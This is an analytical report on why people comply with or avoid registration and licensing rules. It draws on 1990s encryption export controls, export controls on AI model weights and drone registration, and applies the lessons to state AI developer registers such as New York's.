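Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. It let anyone with an ordinary computer encrypt email so well that, as far as outsiders could tell, no intelligence agency could read it. Zimmermann later said he gave it away that year because a Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to their customers' messages. He wanted people to have strong encryption before Congress could act.

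A friend uploaded the program to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and copies soon turned up abroad. It is debatable whether Zimmermann broke the law. He had no licence, but he had not sent the program overseas himself, and no court had decided whether posting software inside the United States counted as exporting it. The federal government investigated him for about three years, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision. By then people around the world were using PGP, and the investigation had made it famous.

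Zimmermann's name was on the program, so the chance of detection (p in the decision rule) was close to one. The law set a severe penalty, but prosecutors would have had to persuade a jury that a man who gave away privacy software was an arms smuggler. They also risked a ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional.

PGP's supporters then found a lawful way to export it. In practice the rules covered source code, the text that programmers write, only when it was on a disk or online. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read. When version 5.0 came out in 1997, its makers printed more than 6,000 pages of code and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers spent over 1,000 hours scanning them and correcting the errors. After that, anyone could copy the program for free. This was avoidance rather than evasion, since the exporters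 did openly what the rules allowed. The government reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not stop the books.

Some protesters preferred mockery. They printed a few lines of encryption code on T-shirts, along with a warning that the shirt was a munition.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn, a software engineer, tested the distinction between printed code and code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code, and officials said the book was outside their control. He then asked about a diskette with the same code. They refused, saying that each program was in its own file and that a user could easily turn it into working software, according to a page kept by the digital rights group EFF. Karn appealed twice within the department and got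 his final refusal in June 1995.

Karn sued and lost. Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code as speech, but he upheld the control because the government was restricting what the diskette could do, not the ideas on it. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey would not second-guess the president on foreign policy. Richey also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List.

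Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short scrambled output and are commonly used for tasks such as checking files for errors. He thought this absurd, and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could become an encryption system. The program took up fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added the hash function. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export the program, a plain-English version of its instructions, or his academic paper about the method. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department dropped its claim about the paper.

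Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code was speech, and later that year that the State Department's licensing was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official approval before speaking. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls, she held its rules unconstitutional too, because they treated encryption more harshly than other software.

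In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one, finding that cryptographers used source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a machine. The majority replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands too, and that this should not give officials power over speech. The majority also found serious faults in the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

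In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to Patel, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing because he could not show that the new rules threatened him. A government lawyer had assured her that officials did not want researchers at conferences emailing them "every time they change something in an algorithm", according to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Bernstein promised to return to court if officials changed their minds.

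Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 officials told him that four of the five programs he submitted needed an export licence, and that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding encryption software "especially functional rather than expressive", as quoted by the Internet Library. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges also said that national security could outweigh the protection, and they sent the case back for the lower court to consider new export rules.

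| Challenger | Court and year | Is source code speech? | Was the control lawful? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996 | Assumed, not decided | Yes | An appeals court sent it back in 1997 because the rules had changed |
| Bernstein | Ninth Circuit, May 1999 | Yes, as cryptographers use it | No | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
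| Junger | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Yes | Not decided | The ruling on speech still stands |

LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* carries a comment from Junger claiming that his case, not the more famous *Bernstein*, is therefore the leading one. He had a point. No surviving appeals court ruling holds that the government cannot license code, although people often cite *Bernstein* as proof of this. The narrower holding that source code is speech did survive, but it leaves the government free to argue that a particular control is justified.

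### The Clipper chip

During these disputes, the government gave people another reason to distrust its encryption policy. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy of it between two federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, combine them and listen to the call.

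The scheme was voluntary, and its supporters argued that it gave people much better encryption than an ordinary phone while preserving wiretaps. Few people outside the government wanted it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters explained it. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose keys were held by the US government.

The chip also had a technical flaw. It sent a block of data with each call to identify the key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum before it would work. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until a fake one passed. With 65,536 possible checksums, this took less than an hour on average. The user could then use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access to the call. Few companies adopted the chip, and the administration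 gave up on it within a few years.

Clipper was separate from the export controls, but officials soon linked the two policies. For two years from December 1996, companies could export medium-strength encryption more easily if they promised to develop products that let the government recover keys. Opponents could reasonably conclude that the government was using its licensing power to get access that Congress had not required. In the decision rule, this increased L, the loss a company could expect from cooperating, because a developer who submitted a program for review had to consider what officials might ask for in return.

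### From a licence to an email

Between 1996 and 2000 the government replaced most individual licences with a single review of each product. It required only a notice for source code that anyone could download.

| From | Products sold by companies | Source code anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | State Department licence in most cases | State Department licence |
| December 1996 | Commerce Department licence, with easier terms for makers who promised key recovery | Commerce Department licence |
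| December 1998 | One review for medium-strength products; stronger ones for banks and some other customers | Commerce Department licence |
| January 2000 | One review for consumer products of any strength | Emailed notice, with no wait for approval |
| June 2010 | Most makers register once, classify their own products and report every year | Emailed notice |
| September 2016 | Yearly report without registration | Emailed notice |
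| March 2021 | Yearly report for fewer products | No notice unless the cryptography is non-standard |

To give notice, the programmer sent officials a web address or a copy of the code, and could then publish immediately. This cut C in the decision rule from months of correspondence to a few minutes. Officials also lost the power to refuse, so the duty changed from licensing to notification. The United States also had an actual register of companies that made encryption from 2010 to 2016. The Commerce Department abolished it after deciding that the yearly reports could supply the same information.

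The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. The White House announced the 2000 reform in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling, so officials had reason to fear another defeat. But software companies had lobbied for years against rules that cost them foreign sales, and more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Programmers abroad were also writing strong encryption that American law did not cover. Without the lawsuits, the government would probably still have had to relax the controls, though perhaps later and with less generous treatment for free software.

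There is some evidence that people sent the notices. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of free software projects, published a list of its programs that contained encryption and told its projects to notify the government before release. Debian, a free operating system, built the notice into its procedure for accepting new software. Both organisations had volunteers who knew the rules, and both wanted to let companies redistribute their work without legal worries, so the benefit B was well above zero.

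Nobody knows how many individual programmers complied. A student who posted a small encryption program on a code-sharing site may never have heard of the rule, and officials had no list of such programs to check against the notices. Officials also showed little interest in enforcing the rule. In the assurance that ended Bernstein's case, they effectively admitted that they did not want all the emails it seemed to require. The Commerce Department evidently did not value the notices much, since it dropped most of them in 2021. Easy notification ended the open defiance, but it is impossible to say whether most people complied or simply had nothing left to protest about.

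### Did the controls work anyway?

In Karn's case, Judge Richey wrote that Karn could not seriously dispute that foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from without the controls, whatever was already available. His point answers the objection that the controls were futile because anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it, as the story of PGP suggests.

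This argument is strongest for mass-market products. A human rights worker might take the trouble to install PGP, but most people use whatever comes with their computer or phone. The companies that made those products could not behave like Zimmermann because they had foreign offices, customers and shareholders. Many sold weakened versions abroad to comply with the rules, and some sold the weaker version at home as well to avoid maintaining two. They were also reluctant to complain. The Ninth Circuit panel cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which companies said they were at the mercy of export officials and had good reason to keep their criticisms to themselves. Strong encryption became standard in web browsers worldwide only after the government relaxed the rules.

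Other things held encryption back too. An American patent on the RSA method, which PGP and web browsers used, did not expire until September 2000. Encryption slowed down the computers of the time, and PGP was hard for beginners to use. The export rules were probably not the main obstacle, because encryption spread slowly even after they had gone. In early 2017, only about half of the web pages that Firefox users loaded came over an encrypted connection.

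The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, as the NSA wanted. It is much harder to judge whether the delay did more good than harm, because the agency does not publish what it was able to read, and criminals could exploit the weakened products too. The delay depended on large companies obeying a rule that individual programmers were defying. That matters for AI because most frontier developers are large companies.

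### Are model weights speech?

A law requiring a licence to release an AI model would revive the argument over whether code is protected speech. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them number by number. Both favour strong AI regulation, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

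The size of a model supports the view that weights are unlike ordinary text. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fit on a portable drive. Printed densely, at 5,000 characters or about 3,750 bytes a page, it would fill roughly 270 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP. Nobody could export it as a book or learn much from reading the printed weights.

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and mistakenly write that the *Bernstein* appeal judges denied that object code was speech. In a footnote, the majority expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. *Bernstein* therefore does not support the comparison, though it may still persuade a court.

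There are also good arguments on the other side. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are speech, and shops sell games as object code. A defender of licensing could reply that the Court was protecting the story and pictures that players see, not the code. But people use language models to produce text and pictures, and Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with them. Printing presses, paper and ink are not speech either, but a government that licensed presses would control what people could print, and in 1983 the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

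Researchers also publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which is close to how Bernstein used code. His case might therefore be a better guide for a university laboratory releasing a model to other scientists than for a company selling access to one. New York's act exempts academic research at accredited colleges, which removes some of the most sympathetic potential challengers to the act.

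### Could a licence for models survive in court?

Even if model weights are speech, requiring a licence to release them could be lawful. Mark and Scher distinguish between a ban on publishing particular information, which courts almost never allow, and an administrative scheme that requires approval under set procedures. They expect a licence for releasing models to count as an administrative scheme and probably to survive a court challenge. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

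Whether an AI licensing rule survived in court would depend heavily on its procedure. The judges in *Bernstein* faulted the encryption rules under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a short, fixed deadline for the decision and quick access to a court. It may also require the government to go to court and prove its case. An AI licence that officials could refuse "in the interests of national security", with no deadline and no appeal, would repeat the mistakes of the encryption rules. A licence that specified which tests a model had to pass, gave officials 60 days to decide and let the developer appeal to a judge would have a much better chance. But officials might need longer than 60 days to test a powerful model, and Congress would struggle to write tests that were still relevant two years later.

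New York's register mostly avoids this problem, though it would face the same challenge if officials treated the filing as a licence. The Sanders–Casar bill is more exposed because it would require a licence.

Developers could also make the opposite argument, that a disclosure rule forces them to speak. Courts usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as a company's name, address and owners. A requirement to publish a safety framework is more open to challenge because it makes a company explain its views on disputed risks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could therefore accept registration and still sue over what it must publish.

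### Exporting model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied export controls to model weights for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though it exempted many transfers by companies from the United States and allied countries. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the department argued that sending advanced models abroad, even to customers in allied countries, made it more likely that countries of concern would obtain them.

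The rule did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. This was a major difference from the encryption controls of the 1990s, which denied encryption the exemption that other publicly available software had. Exempting published weights avoided a fight with the people most likely to sue, but it left a large gap, because a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them to the whole world without one. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application, but those that already planned to publish did not need a licence.

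On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. There is therefore no evidence of how well companies would have complied, though most large developers probably would have, since they already guarded their weights as trade secrets.

China proposed a broader control on 16 October 2026. Under its existing export catalogue, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and only have to register the contract for everything else, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar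 Techs*, and 23 of these 40 involve AI. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company deployed a restricted model on computers abroad or transferred the underlying technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licences. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering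 certain transfers the day it was published.

The exemption exists because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. On its own, it would also give developers a reason to publish before the final rules arrived. Immediate registration makes this harder because officials should hear about a planned transfer while they can still object, whereas American officials had no such warning about PGP.

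Early reports suggest compliance. On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But both companies are prominent and depend on Beijing's goodwill, so their compliance is weak evidence of what smaller developers will do, and state-linked media had good reason to advertise it. It is also unclear whether the duty is legally a registration or a licence. ChinaTechNews describes the same step as both a registration and an approval, and it would be a licence in practice if officials can decline to complete it.

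## Effort and legal doubt: drone registration

Unlike Bernstein and Junger, who knew which rule they were fighting, most Americans with an unregistered drone have probably never read the rule, or meant to register and never did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required hobbyists to register since December 2015, apart from seven months in 2017 after a court ruled against the requirement. Registering takes a few minutes and costs $5. Owners who objected wrote to the agency mainly about fees, privacy and enforcement, and rarely mentioned confiscation. Effort, ignorance and confusion about the law therefore explain more of the non-compliance with drone rules than principle does.

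### A $5 web form

The FAA had long registered aircraft through a paper system, but it did not make hobbyists register until cheap camera drones began appearing near airports. People reported 238 potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015, according to the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). The agency expected people to buy another 800,000 drones in the last quarter of that year, many as Christmas presents. It skipped the usual public comment period and published a registration rule on 16 December that took effect five days later.

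The rule covered drones and model aircraft weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and flown outdoors. A hobbyist gave a name, a postal address and an email address, and received one number to mark on every aircraft he owned. The registration lasted three years. Businesses had to register each aircraft separately. People who already flew had until 19 February 2016 to register.

The FAA estimated that registering all these owners through its paper system would cost them and the agency more than $775 million over five years, compared with $56 million for the web form. An advisory task force wanted no fee, so that as many people as possible would comply, and suggested a tenth of a cent if the law required one. It did, so the FAA charged $5 after a free first month.

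The maximum civil penalty for not registering was $27,500, and a criminal conviction could bring three years in prison. According to the task force, these penalties were meant for drug traffickers and tax evaders. If the fee and a few minutes' typing cost an owner $10, and she expects the full civil penalty if caught, registering is worthwhile whenever she thinks her chance of getting caught is above 1 in 2,750. But the FAA relied mostly on education, and it had not worked out what data it needed to judge this approach, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). An owner who expects only a warning faces almost no expected penalty, so whether she registers depends on whether she has heard of the rule and how easy it is to obey. One commenter warned the FAA that it was repeating the FCC's experience with CB radio.

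### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in *Taylor v FAA* (2015), filing his petition three days after the rule took effect. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 law, which barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The protection applied only to people who flew for fun, followed the safety guidelines of a "community-based organization", kept out of the way of manned aircraft and warned nearby airports.

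The FAA replied that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it was only ending its leniency towards hobbyists. On 19 May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for Taylor. As Lawfare explained, Judge Brett Kavanaugh found that the rule was a new scheme because it created new requirements, fees and penalties. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety, but Kavanaugh answered that the court had to follow the 2012 law as written and that Congress could change it.

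The decision was narrower than it sounded. Garland (2018) later explained in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the rule's fault was covering all model aircraft, including those that section 336 protected. Businesses still had to register. In the FAA's view, so did hobbyists who did not follow the guidelines of a group such as the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American association of model fliers. Taylor asked the court to hold the agency in contempt for continuing to apply the rule to these hobbyists, but the court refused in August 2017. A person who had bought a drone in an electronics shop and belonged to no club probably still had to register, but finding this out required reading a 2012 statute.

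In July the FAA offered to delete the records of hobbyists who qualified for the exemption and to refund their $5, according to AIN's *FAA Offers To Delete Names, Refund Drone Hobbyists* (2017). They had registered online, but to get off the list they had to print a form, certify that they flew within section 336 and mail it to Oklahoma City. FindLaw calculated that they would net $4 at best after paying for postage, paper and ink. The FAA had collected about $4 million in total, according to the aviation magazine *Flying*.

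Congress restored the rule that December in its annual defence bill. Existing registrations then ran for three more years, so someone who had paid $5 in 2016 and ignored the dispute stayed on the register until December 2020. Anyone who had claimed the refund had to register and pay again.

### Did people wait for the courts?

Hundreds of thousands of people registered during the seventeen months before the ruling, even though the lawsuit was still pending. The Academy of Model Aeronautics did not advise its members to refuse, only to wait two months, until the February 2016 deadline, while it looked for a way to avoid the rule.

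The table shows how the register grew. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2021 forecast, gives the counts for 2015 and 2020, and FAA (2023) gives the 2022 count. Fortune (2017), the business aviation association NBAA (2016) and AIN's *FAA’s National Drone Registry Marks First Anniversary* (2016) reported the agency's first-year figures, and DroneLife (2018) reported the next forecast. The last two rows come from the FAA's 2026 forecast.

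| Date | Hobbyists registered |
|---|---|
| End of December 2015 | 137,705 |
| February 2016 | over 325,000 |
| March 2016 | over 400,000 |
| 21 December 2016 | over 616,000 |
| 19 May 2017 (court ruling) | 763,678 |
| Forecast of early 2018 | over 873,000 |
| November 2020 | about 1,140,000 |
| End of 2022 | 1,469,312 |
| End of 2025, everyone who had ever registered | over 1,660,000 |
| 2025, registrations still valid | about 323,000 |

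About 30,000 hobbyists a month registered in the five months before the ruling. Between the ruling and the end of 2017, at most about 15,000 a month did. The ruling probably explains some of the drop, but the earlier period also included the rush after Christmas, and the drone craze was fading. AOPA, an association of private pilots, quoted the FAA as saying that registrations slowed considerably in 2018, when registration was mandatory again.

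It is more surprising that so many people registered when many of them had no duty to. The FAA still told owners on its website that they had to register, and some of them did have to. There is also no sign that owners left the register in large numbers. The total in the FAA's forecasts excludes withdrawn registrations, and it still rose by more than 100,000, which could hardly have happened if a large share of owners had sent in the deletion form. The effort of filling in a form discourages people from leaving a register as well as from joining one.

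### How many drones are there?

DroneLife reported 873,000 registrations and an estimated 1.1 million hobby drones. The ratio of these numbers, 79%, is not a compliance rate, because the FAA extrapolated the estimate from the registrations. The estimate therefore contains no independent information about people who never registered, and the ratio would be similar if half of all owners ignored the rule.

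Sales are a more independent denominator, though they count drones instead of owners. In the 2015 rule the FAA expected buyers to take home 1.6 million hobby drones that year and 1.9 million in 2016, or 3.5 million in all. Many of these would have been toys too light for the rule, and others would have crashed within weeks. The implied compliance rate at the end of 2016 depends almost entirely on how many drones one excludes:

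| Share of the 3.5 million that needed registration | Drones per owner | Owners who should have registered | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 3,500,000 | 18% |
| Half | 1.5 | 1,167,000 | 53% |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 583,000 | 106% |

The last row is possible only if some people registered without owning a drone. The FAA thinks some did, perhaps because registration was free in the first month.

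Newer data are no easier to use. The FAA's low, middle and high estimates of the active hobby fleet in 2025 are 410,000, 1.55 million and 1.93 million drones, and all three are based on people who have registered at some point. The middle estimate also seems too high given the FAA's stated method. The agency says it multiplied the 323,000 current registrants by the average number of drones they fly, which it puts at 3.0, but that gives about 970,000. An estimate of 1.55 million would require an average of nearly five drones per registrant.

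A single year's imports are a poor measure of how many drones should have been registered. Importers brought about 42,000 small drones into the United States in 2025, based on totals by country of origin. Businesses and other non-recreational users alone registered about 126,000 that year. Some of those must have come from old stock, American factories or owners registering late.

The large drop at the bottom of the first table is easier to explain. Because of the three-year extension, no hobbyist's registration expired before December 2020, so the 1.14 million on the list in November 2020 included everyone who had lost interest since 2015. By 2025 the number of valid registrations was 72% lower. The FAA thinks many people took up drones during the pandemic and then gave them up. That fits the timing of cancellations and expiries, which peaked at about 16,300 a month in 2023, three years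 after those people would have registered. But some of them may still be flying with an expired number. The agency has their email addresses and could survey a sample to find out.

### Remote ID

People on the ground usually can't read the registration number on a flying drone. Remote ID is meant to solve this by making the drone broadcast a serial number or other identifier, along with its own position and its operator's. Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast on a suitable phone. Under a rule published in January 2021, hobbyists could buy a drone with the transmitter built in, attach a module to an old one, or fly without either at an approved site. A module broadcasts the drone's takeoff location instead of the operator's current position.

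Some owners objected to being tracked. The owner of RaceDayQuads, a racing drone shop, argued in court that the rule amounted to a warrantless search. The appeals court in Washington rejected his claim in July 2022, holding that people who fly drones in the open generally cannot expect their location to be private. It left room for a later challenge to how police used the data in a particular case.

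The rule's legality was therefore fairly clear more than a year before the compliance deadline for operators, 16 September 2023. The remaining difficulty was practical, because modules were scarce and many clubs were still waiting for the FAA to approve their flying sites. Days before the deadline, the agency conceded that compliance might be "difficult or impossible" for many operators and said it might not punish violations before 16 March 2024. GAO's *Drones* (2024) records that manufacturers had received a similar three-month reprieve in 2022. For an owner who could not buy a module and had no approved site nearby, C in the decision rule was the price of a new drone or the loss of flying for a while.

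GAO also found that the police were not ready to use the broadcasts. State, local and tribal forces knew little about Remote ID, and the FAA's guidance for them did not explain how to use it. An officer who picked up a broadcast could not look up the drone's owner directly and had to ask one of 25 FAA agents covering the whole country. The agents typically answered within 48 hours. All seven police agencies GAO asked said this process would delay them significantly. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were working on a faster system, but neither had a timetable.

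Remote ID also mainly helps the police find people who obey it. Officers can use a drone's broadcast to find its operator, who may have strayed into restricted airspace by mistake, but a drone with no transmitter is as hard to trace as before. The FCC had the same problem with CB radio, where licensed users were more likely to be penalised than unlicensed ones.

The best indirect evidence of owners' compliance is the number of drones they list with the FAA. Hobbyists still need only one registration number, but they must now also list the serial number of each drone with built-in Remote ID, or of each add-on module. According to the FAA, they listed an average of 0.97 aircraft each in 2024 and 1.26 in 2025, which suggests that people were catching up after the grace period ended. Both figures are well below the 3.0 drones that the average registrant flies, but an owner can move one module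 between several aircraft or fly older ones at a club, so the gap doesn't measure disobedience. The 3.0 figure also comes from a survey sent only to registered owners.

A police force or university could measure compliance directly by using sensors to detect drones by radar or from their control signals, then counting how many also broadcast an identity. This would supply the denominator that the register lacks, but it would count flights rather than owners and miss people who fly where there are no sensors.

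### Britain's two registrations

Britain has required drone registration since 30 November 2019. The person responsible for a drone needs an operator ID, which must be renewed every year, and anyone who flies one needs a flyer ID, which is free but requires an online test. Operators put the same number on all their drones, as American hobbyists do. The Civil Aviation Authority first proposed an annual fee of £16.50, then cut it to £9 after protests from drone users and model clubs. Even at £9, three years of registration cost £27, compared with $5 in the United States.

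Annual renewal keeps addresses up to date and removes people who have given up the hobby, but people who still take part may forget to renew. Most of the first people to buy Britain's annual CB radio licence renewed it late or not at all.

On 1 January 2026 Britain lowered the weight at which a pilot needs a flyer ID from 250 grams to 100, which brought in many drones built to stay just under the old limit. Their owners are harder to reach than members of model aircraft clubs, because they bought these drones partly to avoid the rules and had no reason to follow later changes. Britain also began to require Remote ID on the same date, but only for drones in most of its new product classes. Most older and home-built drones with cameras have until 2028. The staggered dates avoid the American mistake of setting a single deadline for every operator before enough Remote ID modules were available,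 but until 2028 a drone that isn't broadcasting an ID may be legal.

### Four reasons for not registering

Drone owners who do not register fall into at least four groups, and the American record gives some idea of their relative size.

Some drone owners do not know they have to register. This was the FAA's main worry in 2015, when it expected many new owners who knew nothing about aviation. It made everyone who registered read a summary of the safety rules first. Nearly 138,000 people registered in the first eleven days, which suggests that publicity helped. But registration was also free that month, so the figures can't separate the effect of publicity from that of price.

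Others know the rule and do not bother to follow it. Many people whose registration has expired probably fall into this group, because the drone still flies and the FAA's reminder is easy to overlook. Registration also brings little benefit, because other hobbyists don't check for a number the way radio amateurs check for a call sign.

People who were waiting for the courts seem to have been a smaller group, since a drone owner with $5 at stake has little reason to follow a lawsuit. Registrations grew quickly while Taylor's case was pending and continued after he won. New York's gun owners, by contrast, did not register even after a judge had upheld the law.

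The objectors were the most visible group and probably the smallest. Their concern about privacy was reasonable. Under the 2015 rule, anyone who entered a registration number on the FAA's website would see the owner's name and address. According to GAO, the FAA now generally keeps this information from the public, which reduces L for an owner who fears burglars or angry neighbours. Remote ID raises L again by showing strangers where the operator is standing.

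The web form is the remedy with the best evidence. Commenters on the 2015 rule put the number of aircraft on the FAA's existing paper register at 357,000, and the online register overtook it in less than three months. Most of those hobbyists would surely not have mailed a paper application with proof of ownership for a toy. Giving each owner a single number probably helped too, since someone with three drones files once instead of three times, but the FAA introduced it together with the web form, so nobody can separate their effects. Building the transmitter into new drones keeps owners from forgetting to broadcast, but it does not register them. If an owner never gives the FAA the drone's serial number, the police will receive a working signal that they cannot match to a name.

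### Paperwork for small AI developers

Filing with New York's AI register takes little effort for the large companies it covers. If the lawyers' time costs $50,000, that is 0.01% of the smallest company's revenue.

Duties that apply regardless of revenue, such as New York's incident reports and the EU's notifications, could be harder on small developers, but they cover only developers whose training runs reach a computing threshold. At the rental price used earlier, a training run costs about $139 million at New York's threshold and $14 million at the EU's, so a developer covered by either rule can afford $50,000 for a lawyer.

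Academic developers near a lower threshold would be much more like the person who got a drone for Christmas than like OpenAI. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Training such a model would cost about $139,000 at the same price. A university biology laboratory could pay for that from an ordinary grant, and $50,000 of legal work would add more than a third to the cost. The laboratory might also not know that a rule written for large AI companies applied to it.

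The drone remedies would also suit AI researchers. A laboratory could register once and add models to that registration, instead of filing again for each of forty slightly different versions. Training software could count operations automatically and warn researchers as they approached the threshold, since a student who has rented computers from three companies may not know the total. The first filing could be free.

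Large companies could also face a rule they cannot obey in time. If there are too few qualified auditors when Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, the state will have to either punish companies for a shortage they did not cause or announce a grace period, as the FAA did with Remote ID. It could avoid this choice by having the duty begin only when enough auditors are available.

### Waiting for a federal override

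Taylor won because Congress had forbidden the FAA to make the rule he challenged. An AI developer would find that argument hard to use against New York's register, because the legislature itself ordered companies to file. It would work better against any requirement that DIGIT, the state's AI office, added to the form without clear authority. It would also have suited a challenge to Biden's order, which had no AI statute behind it. No developer needed to bring one, because the order lasted only fifteen months, and any company that had put off its reports until the order ended no longer had to file them.

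The bigger doubt about the state laws is whether a federal lawsuit or a new act of Congress will override them, so a developer might ask whether to file in January 2027 or wait.

Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that a court or Congress will block New York's law within six months. Filing would cost it $50,000 in legal work and a $1 million fee for its share of the scheme's costs. If it waits and the law is blocked, it saves $1.05 million, so waiting has an expected benefit of $210,000. If the law survives, the company still owes the fee, plus about $180,000 in daily penalties, for an expected cost of $144,000. On these figures it should wait. But the attorney general's penalty of up to $1 million makes filing the better choice if the company sees more than about an 8% chance of having to pay it in full. A court order to stop serving New York customers would cost far more.

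Most of the benefit of waiting in this example comes from the fee. If New York promised to refund it should the courts strike down the law, as the FAA refunded hobbyists' $5, the expected benefit of waiting would drop from $210,000 to $10,000, and even the daily penalty would be enough to make the company file. The state could also promise to delete the statements. It would have to act on these promises only if the law were struck down.

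A company with good lawyers can wait more safely by suing and asking a judge to suspend the duty to register while the case continues. If the judge agrees, the company breaks no rule by not filing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, such an order from a federal court usually protects only those who brought the case, so a smaller developer would have to join the suit, belong to an association that did, or comply. Legal doubt therefore helps the companies that find registration easiest more than it helps others.

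Winning in court might not remove the duty to register. In Taylor's case the court struck down the rule for one group of hobbyists and left it in place for everyone else. A judge could similarly decide that federal law overrides New York's safety requirements but not its register of names and addresses. Congress could also create a national register later, and a company that had waited would then have to file, as did the hobbyists who had taken back their $5 fee.

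## Products and models designed to fall below a threshold

American hobbyists do not have to register drones that weigh less than 250 grams. In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI launched one that weighed 249 grams, which hobbyists could legally leave unregistered. A duty that begins at a threshold applies in full just above it and not at all just below, so manufacturers have a reason to trim a product that would end up slightly over. They usually don't do this for a product that would be far over, because getting it under the threshold would mean giving up too much.

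Officials should sometimes welcome products designed to fall below a threshold. This kind of avoidance does little harm if the quantity in the rule, such as weight, is also what makes the product dangerous. If the danger comes from something else, makers can reduce the quantity without making the product safer.

### Drones, browsers and rifles

DJI clearly designed the Mavic Mini around the law. In Japan, where the rules then applied to drones of 200 grams or more, it sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery.

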